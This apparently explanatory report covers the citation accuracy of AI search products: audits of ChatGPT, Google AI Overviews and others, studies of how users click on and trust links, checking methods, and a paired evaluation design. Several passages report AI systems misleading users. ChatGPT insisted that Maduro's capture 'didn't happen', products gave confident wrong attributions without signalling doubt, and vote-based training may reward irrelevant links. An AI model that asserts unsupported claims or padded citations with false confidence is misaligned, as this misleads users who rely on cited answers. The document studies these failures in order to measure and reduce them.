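A product can make checking much faster by requiring the model to copy the sentence it relies on, because ordinary software can then confirm almost instantly that the words appear on the page. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the software makes made-up quotations impossible by blocking any word that departs from the source while the model is writing a quotation.

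Without such a restriction, the result depends on the model. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of medical answers, three small models failed to attach an exact quotation to more than 40% of their claims, while the larger models nearly always complied. Claude Opus 5 quoted its sources exactly every time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. A product that switches to a small model for speed may therefore lose this safeguard.

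The quotations also lengthen the answer. If the model writes 100 tokens per second, adding a 25-token quotation for each of ten claims takes 2.5 seconds. More importantly, an exact quotation may not support the claim. In the Harbour Street example, a check for matching words would pass the newspaper's 31% rise, although that figure was a forecast.

### Reading more of each page

Models given more time don't necessarily spend it reading. In *FS-Researcher* (2026), a research agent that works in rounds made 72% more searches but opened only 28% more pages when the number of rounds was doubled from 5 to 10. If GPT-5.4 behaved the same way in Onweller and colleagues' experiment, it would have found many more potential sources without reading its sources much more closely.

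Chaganti tested closer reading directly by having the laptop model write reports on 63 research questions, using either the first 400 or the first 1,500 characters of each source the search found. With the longer extracts, the share of claims that were supported rose from 45% to 58%, and most of the gain came from the first 400 extra characters. When a second entailment model was used for scoring, the share rose from 44% to 61%. The reports grew by about 235 tokens, and each task still took around 45 seconds. The longer extracts may have helped partly because they reached past the abstract.

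Closer reading could not supply sources that the search had missed. The reports cited about 40% of the important papers with either length of extract, because the search had found only 43% of them. More searching is worth the wait when the evidence is missing, as it often was in the low-effort runs of *BrowseComp-Plus*. Once the system has found a suitable page, the experiments suggest that time is better spent reading more of it and checking the finished claim against it.

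A company can sometimes spend more time on checking and still answer faster overall. Maheshwari and colleagues report that correcting links after writing improved their system's overall accuracy by a relative 15.5%. They estimate that this could allow Amazon to switch to a model that is three times as fast and costs a twelfth as much, with similar results. In the Harbour Street example, the time saved could offset the 1.2 seconds it takes to open the pages.

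## What observation of live products shows

Most of the experiments so far used systems that researchers had built or could alter. With a live product, outsiders can record what it searches for, repeat the same question and open the links in its answers, but they can't swap the model or stop the web from changing. These methods work well for measuring how products behave, but much less well for finding out why.

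### How much ChatGPT searches

When ChatGPT answers in a browser, its server sends a data stream that includes information the user doesn't see, such as the search queries and the pages they found. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded these streams between March 29 and July 29, 2026, for *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*. They took real users' questions from the Search Arena collection, ranging from simple look-ups to requests for analysis, and asked most of them 20 times.

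| Setting | Questions | Answers recorded | Queries per answer | Search rounds per answer | Pages found | Pages cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 32 | 547 | 2.36 | 1.18 | 39.4 | 5.91 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 80 | 1,600 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 18.7 | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30 | 491 | 11.82 | 3.20 | 73.5 | 7.81 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 80 | 1,600 | 1.45 | 1.04 | 23.5 | 6.53 |

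GPT-5.4 Thinking ran about 11 times as many queries as GPT-5.3 Instant and found four times as many pages, but it cited only 41% more. A reader who sees six links under one answer and eight under another can't tell that the first took one query and the second took a dozen. GPT-5.3 Instant also ran fewer than half as many queries as GPT-5.2 Instant, another quick setting, and found fewer than half as many pages, but it cited almost as many.

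GPT-5.4 Thinking, the slow setting, sent 4,077 queries after its first round, and only 13 repeated an earlier one. The later queries were also narrower. The share restricted to a particular website rose from 25% in the first round to 55% afterwards, and the share with an exact phrase in quotation marks rose from 1% to 23%. For the Harbour Street question, a later query might search only the council's website and find the traffic report. About 11% of answers to simple look-ups took more than one round, compared with 74% to 88% of answers to other kinds of questions.

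GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking did not answer the same questions, because OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 before Jiang and colleagues could finish. The 30 questions for GPT-5.4 Thinking may have been harder, but a few hard questions can't explain the whole difference, since it ran several queries in 99% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The queries were also missing from 261 of the GPT-5.3 streams, and the count of cited pages includes some that ChatGPT attaches to a reference but doesn't display separately.

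The researchers did not measure how long the answers took or whether the cited pages supported them. More searching may therefore have made the links better, worse or no different. ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 in October, so the figures may no longer describe what its users get.

The snippets in the streams hint at how much of each page the model may have seen. Among pages with a snippet, GPT-5.3 Instant tended to cite those with longer ones. Snippets of at least 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, appeared with 16.5% of cited pages and 1.5% of uncited pages. The model may have read more of a page than its snippet, but if it didn't, it cited most of these pages based on only a few sentences.

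### The same question, asked again

Repeating a question often brought up different pages. With GPT-5.3 Instant, 41% of all the pages found for a question appeared in only one of its 20 runs, and 9% appeared in at least 14. Jiang and colleagues also measured how far the pages in any two runs overlapped:

overlap = pages found in both runs ÷ pages found in either run

The average overlap in pages between runs was 0.30. At that level, two runs that each found 20 pages would have about nine in common. GPT-5.5 Instant was no more consistent, at 0.29. Counting websites instead of exact pages raised the overlap to about 0.4 for both settings, so ChatGPT often returned to the same site but found a different page there.

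An auditor who asks each question once gets one of many possible answers, and asking again might produce different links. This variation matters less for an average over thousands of answers than for a comparison based on a few striking examples. The auditor may also test the wrong model. In two of the researchers' sessions, ChatGPT switched to a fallback model without notice, after 14 and 16 successful runs.

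### Ordinary search and deep research

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues compared quick and slow modes more broadly in *DeepTRACE* (August 27, 2025), putting 303 questions to the public websites of several products. Of these, 168 were leading questions on debated issues, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. The other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and judged whether each listed page supported each statement.

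The table gives citation precision, which the researchers call citation accuracy. It also gives the share of relevant statements that none of the listed pages supported, including pages the answer didn't link to at that statement.

| Product and mode | Statements per answer | Citation precision | Unsupported statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT search, GPT-4.5 | 12.0 | 39.8% | 47.0% |
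| ChatGPT search, GPT-5 | 34.9 | 31.4% | 58.9% |
| ChatGPT deep research, GPT-5 | 141.6 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| Perplexity search | 18.8 | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Bing Chat search | 10.5 | 65.8% | 23.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| You.com search | 13.9 | 68.3% | 30.8% |
| You.com deep research | 52.7 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| You.com ARI | 39.1 | 39.3% | 62.9% |
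| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 50.3% | 53.6% |

Citation precision was 48 percentage points higher in ChatGPT's deep research than in its GPT-5 search. The gains were much smaller at Perplexity (9 points) and You.com (4 points), and Microsoft's slower mode scored 4 points lower than its ordinary search. ARI, a second research mode at You.com, listed an average of 199 sources per answer and had the lowest precision of the research modes. Precision across these modes ranged from 39% to 79%, rounded to 40–80% in the paper's abstract. Gemini's figure is uncertain because it is 40.3% in the paper's text but 50.3% in the table.

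The shares of unsupported statements are harder to believe. Perplexity's deep research answers averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 links per statement, or about six links per answer. With a precision of 58%, three or four of those links supported their statements. But only about seven of the 30 statements were relevant to the question, and if 97.5% of those lacked support, only about 0.2 relevant statements per answer were supported. The 58% and the 97.5% can both be right only if nearly all the supporting links were attached to irrelevant statements, such as introductions. Multiplying averages is imprecise, but the gap is very wide.

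ChatGPT's figures also appear to contain an error. For GPT-5 search, the paper reports that 41.1% of statements were relevant and that 58.9% of the relevant ones were unsupported. These percentages add up to exactly 100%, as do those for GPT-5 deep research (87.5% and 12.5%) and for ARI, although the paper's definitions give no reason why they should. One percentage in each pair may have been calculated from the other by mistake, so the apparent fall in unsupported statements from 58.9% to 12.5% is weak evidence that deep research helped.

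Citation precision doesn't have this problem, though GPT-5's judgments of support correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 over 100 checks). The ChatGPT comparison is the most informative because both modes used a version of GPT-5. It suggests that a search-heavy product can have much better links than its quick counterpart, even though Onweller and colleagues found that links got worse with more searching.

 

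Deep research also wrote four times as many statements, and nobody timed the answers, so extra time is only one possible cause.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

U.S. forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Hours later, after major news organizations had reported the capture, an editor at Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity rejected the premise of the question and wrote that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Claude and Google got the news right, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

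Wired attributed the errors to training data, which ended in September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When the center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center concluded that ChatGPT had failed to start a search the first time. According to the center, products don't run a live search for every question because searches use a lot of computing power and lengthen the wait.

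This account of a routing failure is plausible, but the Tow Center inferred it from the answers, without a log of the searches. The first answer could also have followed a search that found only old pages. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after the original error and found that OpenAI had apparently fixed it. If so, the correct answer on January 5 may reflect that fix, and doesn't show that the same routing system gave different results on different days.

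A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that Perplexity spent less computing on the answer. If CJR is right, Perplexity did so because of a mistaken fraud warning, and not necessarily to answer faster.

The case concerns answer accuracy rather than citation accuracy, since neither account mentions any links. But it shows why the decision whether to search matters. If a model's training data is out of date and it doesn't search, checking its links afterward can't supply the missing news.

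### Four products in 2023

Checking the linked pages gives a better idea of how often citations fail. Liu and colleagues collected answers to 1,450 questions from four products in February and March 2023. The questions included old Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay topics from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four people recruited online judged whether the linked pages supported each sentence, and rated from 1 to 5 how useful each answer seemed.

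| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Raters found the product with the most precise citations the least useful and the one with the least precise citations the most useful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and usefulness. The four products' averages in the table give the same figure, so the correlation is between products and doesn't establish that the more useful answers within any one product had less precise citations. The average usefulness ratings differed by less than 0.3 points, and Perplexity scored slightly higher than NeevaAI on both measures.

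Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, and a page almost always supports a sentence copied from it. But a copied sentence may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat gave accurate links but copied statements about biological evolution, which were of little use.

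Average recall also varied with the kind of question, from 63% for Google searches with a short factual answer to 44% for the All Souls essay topics, which usually have no ready-made answer online. NeevaAI declined to answer 23% of the questions, while the others answered nearly all of them. The audit is now mainly of historical interest, since much better models have replaced the ones behind these products.

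### Finding the source of a quotation

In February 2025, the Tow Center gave eight AI search products a narrower task. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave the products an excerpt from each, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results.

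AI search products answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly in a test where researchers checked by hand whether each answer gave the right article, publisher and web address. Perplexity got 37% of its queries wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, but it indicated uncertainty only 15 times and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times.

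Many links did not work. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to an error page, and more than half of Gemini's answers had made-up or broken addresses. The problem now seems smaller. In a more recent test by Onweller and colleagues, nearly all the links from commercial models opened, though the task was different.

The Tow Center compared two paid products, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, with their free counterparts. Both paid products gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. Suppose a free product gets 60 excerpts right, gets 60 wrong and declines 80, while the paid one gets 80 right, gets 100 wrong and declines 20. The paid product finds more sources, but its answers are more likely to be wrong.

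Grok 3 got 94% of its answers wrong, so it could have identified at most 12 excerpts correctly, only a handful more than Grok 2. A paid version is also not necessarily slow. The Tow Center didn't time the answers, and Grok 2 and Grok 3 are different models.

Some publishers had also disallowed the products' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A wrong answer about one of their articles may reflect a lack of access, though the product could still have returned no answer instead of a guess. The researchers ran each query only once and expected that repeat runs would often give different answers.

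### Google's AI Overviews

Three large audits of Google's AI Overviews have produced very different results. In the largest, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches into Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, divided the overviews into 98,020 single-fact claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages.

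| Verdict | Share of claims |
| --- | --- |
| A page states the claim explicitly | 84.6% |
| A page supports the claim in broader terms | 4.4% |
| No page mentions the claim | 7.0% |
| A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| The pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three categories make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. These claims were spread unevenly, with 42% of the overviews having none and 3% having more unsupported claims than supported ones. The credibility of the sources made little difference to how well an overview's claims matched them.

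The true share may be lower than 11% because Xu and colleagues couldn't read pages on social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the links. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, largely because weather pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them, so an overview could have given the right temperature and still failed.

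However, the method was lenient about where links appeared, because it compared each claim with all the pages that an overview cited. If the herbicide claim in the lawn answer linked to the page about dandelions, it would still pass as long as another link led to the right page. A claim with no link beside it could pass in the same way. The method could therefore miss the wrong-source errors that were common in Amazon's system.

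The judge model seems to have been reliable under these rules. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and disagreed with two, both of which were too generous. But the model missed about 17% of the facts when it split the overviews into individual facts, and nobody knows whether the missing facts were better or worse supported than the ones it found.

### Overviews on health questions

Xu and colleagues found the best support in the health category, where 94.8% of claims passed. In an audit five months later, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found a rate about half that. They sent Google 3,611 health questions on September 16–18, taken from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic medical conversations. HallOumi, a small model trained to check statements against documents, then compared each statement in Google's answers with the pages cited for it.

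Of the 12,175 statements that could be scored, 47.1% had support. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

HallOumi was too strict, accepting 54% of a sample of 100 statements when people accepted 67%. After correcting for this, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements had support, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no link. Counting these as unsupported and leaving out statements with unreadable pages gives a citation recall of about 33%, or 40% after the correction.

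Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions partly explain the gap between the two audits. Their questions had a median length of 31 words, whereas 72% of the overviews in the earlier audit answered searches of five words or fewer. But within their own sample, support fell only from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex. HallOumi's strictness can't explain the whole gap either, because the human reviewers' figure of 67% was also far below 94.8%. Comparing statements only with their own links, instead of with every page in the overview, may account for much of the rest. Google could also have changed the product between the audits, and the earlier health figure came from only 74 overviews.

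The health audit also tested whether overviews with better links gave better answers. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The grades were almost unrelated to the share of supported statements (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without links scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with links. One possible reason is the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues described, but the audit couldn't confirm it.

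### More accurate answers with worse links

The third audit comes closest to a before-and-after test. Oumi, the AI company that made HallOumi, ran it for the New York Times, checking 4,326 Google searches using SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions. It ran one round in October, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and another in February, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy improved between the rounds, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

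With about nine in ten answers correct in the second round, only around 40% of all the answers were both correct and fully supported.

Google said the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. HallOumi's strictness probably inflated both percentages, but if it was equally strict in both rounds, that wouldn't by itself produce a 19-point rise. The new model may have written longer answers with more details to support, or Google may have changed how it chooses links. The results don't show whether the newer overviews appeared faster or slower, so speed is only one of many possible causes.

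### One answer, several failure rates

These audits can't be ranked because each counts something different. For example, the lawn answer from the first section has five claims and six links, and the second page on mowing might also recommend reseeding in early autumn.

| What the auditor counts | Failures | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links that don't open | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| Claims that no page in the answer supports | 1 of 5 | 20% |
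| Links that don't support their own claim | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Claims that their own links don't support | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The second row uses Xu and colleagues' rule, the third uses one close to that in *DeepTRACE*, and the fourth uses one that resembles the health audit's. A product with an 11% failure rate under the second rule could therefore have worse links than one with a 30% rate under the fourth. The Tow Center's 60% figure doesn't fit any row because it measures how often products failed to identify an article.

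None of the audits recorded how long the answers took, so their failure rates can't be attributed to speed. Jiang and colleagues recorded how much ChatGPT searched but didn't check the cited pages, and the auditors who checked pages had no record of the searches. Combining the two kinds of data would show whether answers based on a single query have worse links. Question difficulty could still confound that comparison, because ChatGPT may search more when a question is hard, and answers to hard questions may have worse links at any speed.

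## Whether users notice bad links, and how they can check them

Ordinary users open very few of the linked pages, unlike the auditors in the previous section, who opened every page they could. Experiments suggest that links can make people trust an answer more even if one of the links is broken.

### How often people open the sources

The best-known figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which tracked the web browsing of 900 U.S. adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits. They made 12,593 different searches that produced a summary, so the figure is based on perhaps one or two hundred clicks.

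The true rate could be slightly higher or lower. The researchers counted only the first three links in each summary, although 88% of summaries cited three or more sources. But if a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they credited the click to the summary. They also repeated the searches in April to see what the pages contained, and some summaries may have changed by then. If users commonly checked sources, the study would probably still have shown it.

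People who saw a summary also clicked on ordinary results less often, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the difference remained after they accounted for the person searching and the wording of the query, though they don't claim that the summaries caused the difference. They also note that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

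A newer field experiment tested whether AI Overviews cause people to click less. A browser extension removed the overviews from Google for a random group of users and left them in place for the rest. Agarwal (2026) reports that when an overview appeared, it reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. The experiment lasted two weeks and had more than 1,000 participants, according to the researchers' account in ProMarket. Overviews therefore make people less likely to open the other pages that might reveal a mistake.

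Surveys give higher figures for chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 9% of people in 27 markets use chatbots for news and 4% say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, which is roughly four in ten of those users. Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (2026), an article about an Ipsos survey for a publishers' body, reports that one in four ChatGPT users in the UK say they click through to links. People may overstate how often they click, and those who get news from chatbots tend to be unusually interested in news.

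People who click a link aren't necessarily checking it, either. Among chatbot users who click through to news sources, 51% say they want more detail. The Decoder reports from the same survey that 44% want to verify facts and 43% want to check the source. Some of the people behind Pew's 1% may also have only wanted to read more.

### Links and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to type ten questions of their own into a website. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the site added zero, one or five citations to each. Some participants got citations from a Google search for the text of the answer. The researchers called these citations valid, although nobody checked that the pages supported the answer. Other participants got random citations from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from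 1 to 10.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five citations could easily be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues report in their abstract that citations increased trust even when they were random, but the evidence is weak. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, they found that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and that random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones. Random citations therefore added only about 0.13 points. With about 870 ratings in one group and 1,064 in the other, a difference that small could be due to chance.

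In this experiment, checking a citation meant holding the mouse over its number to see the web address. People did this for 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10%, and trusted those answers less, though they may have checked because they already had doubts. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations (7.55 compared with 7.73), and their trust in later answers didn't fall.

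Noticing the problem is also unlikely to explain why people gave random citations lower ratings, because they could recognize a random citation only by checking it. If they checked a tenth of the answers, their ratings of those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to lower the overall average by 0.27. An average of 7.55 is much too high for such a drop. The two groups may have differed in how readily they trusted answers.

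*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 U.S. adults. Participants read nine answers from Google's AI search on topics such as gun control and adult vaccines. One group saw the answers with clickable links, and another saw the same text without them. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. Both effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance.

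To test how bad links affect trust, Li and Aral used seven of the answers. For each participant, they picked three at random and replaced one link in each with a link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. A bad link made no clear difference even in the first answer people read, on which they spent the most time.

The paper concludes that links increase trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". That is reasonable for an answer with one broken link, but the experiment didn't test answers in which every link was bad. The result for irrelevant pages is also too imprecise to confirm or refute the conclusion, because its margin of error, about 0.13 points, is larger than the whole benefit of having links. The experiment also left out the most common fault in Onweller and colleagues' tests, a link to a page on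 the right topic that doesn't contain the claim.

People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made roughly one extra click for every three answers. Li and Aral counted clicks anywhere on the page, including on the rating questions, so how many people opened a source is unknown.

In *Search Arena*, users asked their own questions, compared two answers from unnamed models, and could vote for the better one. They tended to prefer answers with more links. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model classified links as supporting, contradicting, or irrelevant to the claims they were cited for. The number of irrelevant links was almost as strongly associated with winning votes as the number of supporting links (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). Contradicting links had no clear effect.

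These are correlations, and users also preferred longer answers, so answers with many links may have won partly because they contained more information. Still, the votes didn't favor supporting links over irrelevant ones by much. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit, the product with the least precise links got the highest ratings for usefulness.

### Why companies may get few complaints

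When users rarely open links, a company can make its citations worse without receiving many more complaints. Suppose it compares 100,000 answers from a faster version of its product with 100,000 from the old one, and the share of bad links has risen from 20% to 30%. If users open one link in 1% of answers, they open 1,000 links in each group, including 200 bad ones in the old version and 300 in the new one. If one in ten users who open a bad link notices the problem and presses the thumbs-down button, the company gets 20 complaints about the old version and 30 about the new one.

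Users also press that button for other reasons. If each group presses it about 1,000 times for those reasons, the count would typically vary by about 30 from one test to the next by chance. The company couldn't distinguish the ten extra complaints about links from that variation, so a test that also reflects the shorter wait could favor the new version.

Clicks don't help much either, because the company's records don't distinguish a user who skipped the sources after getting a correct answer from one who skipped them and believed a false answer. The *Search Arena* results suggest that training the model on users' votes instead could reward extra links whether or not they support the answer.

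When users do complain, it is also likely to be about dead links, which are easier to spot than on-topic pages that lack the claim. This may help explain why Onweller and colleagues found so many more of these pages than dead links when they tested commercial models.

### How to check an answer

A reader can find many bad links by starting with quick checks and using slower ones when a claim matters. Suppose someone asks about taking a dog on the ferry to Skerry Island, a made-up place. The answer makes three claims, each with a link.

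| Claim | Linked page | What the page says |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs travel free on the ferry. | The ferry company's pet policy | "Dogs travel free on all sailings." |
| Dogs must wear a muzzle on the ferry. | A guide to visiting the island with a dog | "Dogs must wear a muzzle on the island's buses." |
| An adult return ticket costs £14. | A travel website's list of fares | "Adult return: £14", under the heading "2024 fares" |

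The first link is sound. The second page is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim, and the third is out of date because the fare is now £17.

**Opening the link** takes a few seconds and will reveal a dead link or a page about something else. All three links pass this check because each page opens and is about the island or its ferry. A page that doesn't open may require a subscription or be temporarily unavailable, so a failed link doesn't prove that the source was invented.

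**A reader can search the page for the number, name or date** with the "find in page" command that most browsers have. Searching for "free", "muzzle" and "14" finds all three, so the bad links pass this check too, but the search takes the reader straight to the relevant lines. If a word doesn't appear, the page may still support the claim in other words, or the information may be inside an image or a closed menu.

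A reader who checks the whole sentence, the sentences on either side and the heading above them will see that the muzzle rule applies to buses. They could still miss a condition elsewhere on the page, such as a footnote saying that dogs are not allowed on the ferry in August.

**Users can check the page's date and the original source.** The heading "2024 fares" is a warning that the price may have changed. The ferry company's website gives the current fare as £17, so the link supports a claim that is no longer true. A page may have no date, or a recent "last updated" date that refers to some other change. Finding the same fare on five travel websites is little extra evidence if they all copied it from the same place.

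**A reader can ask again in a slow mode** and compare the two answers claim by claim. Suppose the slow answer has nine links, says that dogs travel free but must be on a lead, and gives the fare as £17. The two answers give different fares, and only the first mentions muzzles, so those are the claims to check. The nine links don't settle either question, because several of the pages could repeat the same mistake. Claims that appear in both answers could also be wrong, since both modes may have used the same outdated page.

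Few people will check every sentence this way, so it makes sense to start with the claims that would cause the most trouble if wrong. For someone whose dog won't tolerate a muzzle, a mistake about whether muzzles are required matters more than a £3 error in the fare.

The links may also cover only part of the answer. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) examined 274 product recommendations from Google's Gemini and found that the text with links attached made up a median of 39% of the answer. The rest may be true and supported by pages the model read, but a reader who checks only the links won't learn whether it is. To check an important claim that has no link, the reader has to search for it separately.

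### Why one bad link doesn't prove that speed was the cause

The muzzle error, like the reseeding link in the lawn answer, could have come from reading only a snippet or from misreading the full page.

One better answer from the slow mode doesn't show that the slow mode is more reliable. If both modes get the muzzle rule wrong in 30% of attempts, a reader who asks each mode once has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of getting a wrong answer from the fast mode and a right one from the slow mode. About one reader in five would then see apparent evidence against the fast mode, even though both modes are equally reliable.

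### Tools that make checking easier

A product can make checking easier by showing an exact quotation from the source beside the claim. With the full sentence about muzzles, readers could see the mistake without opening the page. But quoting only "Dogs must wear a muzzle" would make the mistake look more convincing.

A link can also open a page at a highlighted passage. Many browsers allow this if the web address includes a few words from the page. The reader can then see the surrounding text, which a short quotation leaves out. If the wording has changed since the link was made, the page may open without a highlight. The passage could also be so far down the page that the reader misses a heading such as "2024 fares". It is uncertain how many more errors people catch with a quotation or a highlighted link.

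*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the source of any phrase a reader selects. The method first rewrites the phrase so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "they" with "consumers", and then looks for passages that support it. Because this happens only when a reader asks, it doesn't delay the original answer.

The researchers tested several versions on long answers and multi-document summaries. The table shows results for the version in which a language model chose the passages and the original text had no citations. The researchers used an entailment model to check whether the passages supported each fact.

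| Text to check | What the reader gets | Average length, excluding common words | Facts supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers | All source documents | 4,637 words | 71.0% |
| Long answers | Selected passages | 38 words | 65.4% |
| Summaries | All source documents | 1,682 words | 84.5% |
| Summaries | Selected passages | 32 words | 49.7% |

For long answers, the method cut the reading by more than 99% with little loss of support, but it did much worse on summaries. The researchers also checked 20 examples of each kind by hand. With selected passages instead of full documents, the share of supported facts fell from 91% to 60% for long answers and from 92% to 39% for summaries. The passages often left out the broader subject. In one case, they covered the issues at a confirmation hearing but didn't mention that it was for the Supreme Court.

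A reader who relied only on these passages could therefore reject a claim that the full page supports. The method also returned a passage for every fact in these tests, so a returned passage isn't evidence that the claim is supported. Hirsch and colleagues used a language model to simulate the phrases readers might select. They didn't test whether the method helped real readers find more errors or save time.

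Li and Aral tested one aid for readers, which highlighted some statements in green to show that Google had found similar content and others in orange to show that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust in the answers by 0.16 points on average. Trust was 0.34 points lower when people saw only the orange warnings than when they saw both colors. A visible warning therefore had a much larger effect than a broken link.

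But people also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer, so the colors didn't encourage them to read more carefully. Li and Aral measured trust in the whole answer, so it's unclear whether readers became more doubtful of the orange statements or of everything around them.

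## How evaluators can tell whether a faster version cites worse

Users open so few links that a company has to open the links itself to find out whether a faster version of its product cites worse. It usually needs hundreds of answers to tell a real decline from the ordinary variation between answers.

### A paired test

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, designed a test for a similar problem, namely whether techniques that make a language model cheaper to run also make its answers worse. Kaplan writes that the main parts of the design would work equally well for context compression or for giving the model fewer search results. Adapted to citations, the test has eight steps:

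1. Choose questions that resemble real use. A company can draw them from its own logs, and an outsider can use a public collection of users' questions. Include enough local, recent and many-part questions to report on them separately.
2. Send each question to both versions at the same time, several times each, in new chats with memory turned off.
3. Record the time to the first word and to the complete answer, and count the searches, opened pages and links. If the fast version isn't faster on these questions, its links can't show what speed does.
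4. Save every cited page at once.
5. Split each answer into single claims by a fixed rule, and note which links belong to each claim and which claims have none.
6. Have a judge decide whether each page supports its claim, without knowing which version wrote it.
7. Have people check a random sample of the verdicts from each version.
8. Subtract the fast version's score from the slow version's on each question, and average the differences.

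Evaluators have to test the fast and slow versions at the same time because the sources a product cites change from day to day. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) asked Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google's Gemini the same 200 questions on each of three shopping topics every day for nine days. National Geographic's website received about 3% of Gemini's citations on bird feeders on the first day and almost none afterwards. An evaluator who had tested a slow version on the first day and a fast one on the second could easily have blamed speed for the change.

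Jiang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers also vary within a day. When Sielinski repeated a question, the median overlap in cited websites was 0.50 for Perplexity and about 0.30 for Gemini. With SearchGPT, the margin of error sometimes shrank and then grew again as the number of questions increased. Setting the number of questions in advance is therefore safer than stopping once the result looks precise.

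Kaplan ran the unmodified model twice on every prompt and compared the two runs. Their true difference is zero, so a clear gap would have meant the test was faulty. The runs differed by 0.05 points on a seven-point quality scale, well within chance. In a search product, evaluators could use this comparison to detect whether the second run was reusing stored results from the first.

In a second control, the model ran on the faster software in a way that should not have changed its output, and this revealed two programming errors. An engineer testing a search product could run the fast version's code with every time-saving setting turned off.

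The test should also detect a real loss. Kaplan included two versions already known to be worse, and the test ranked them correctly. An evaluator could replace one link in ten with another from the same answer and confirm that measured precision falls.

### Choosing a judge

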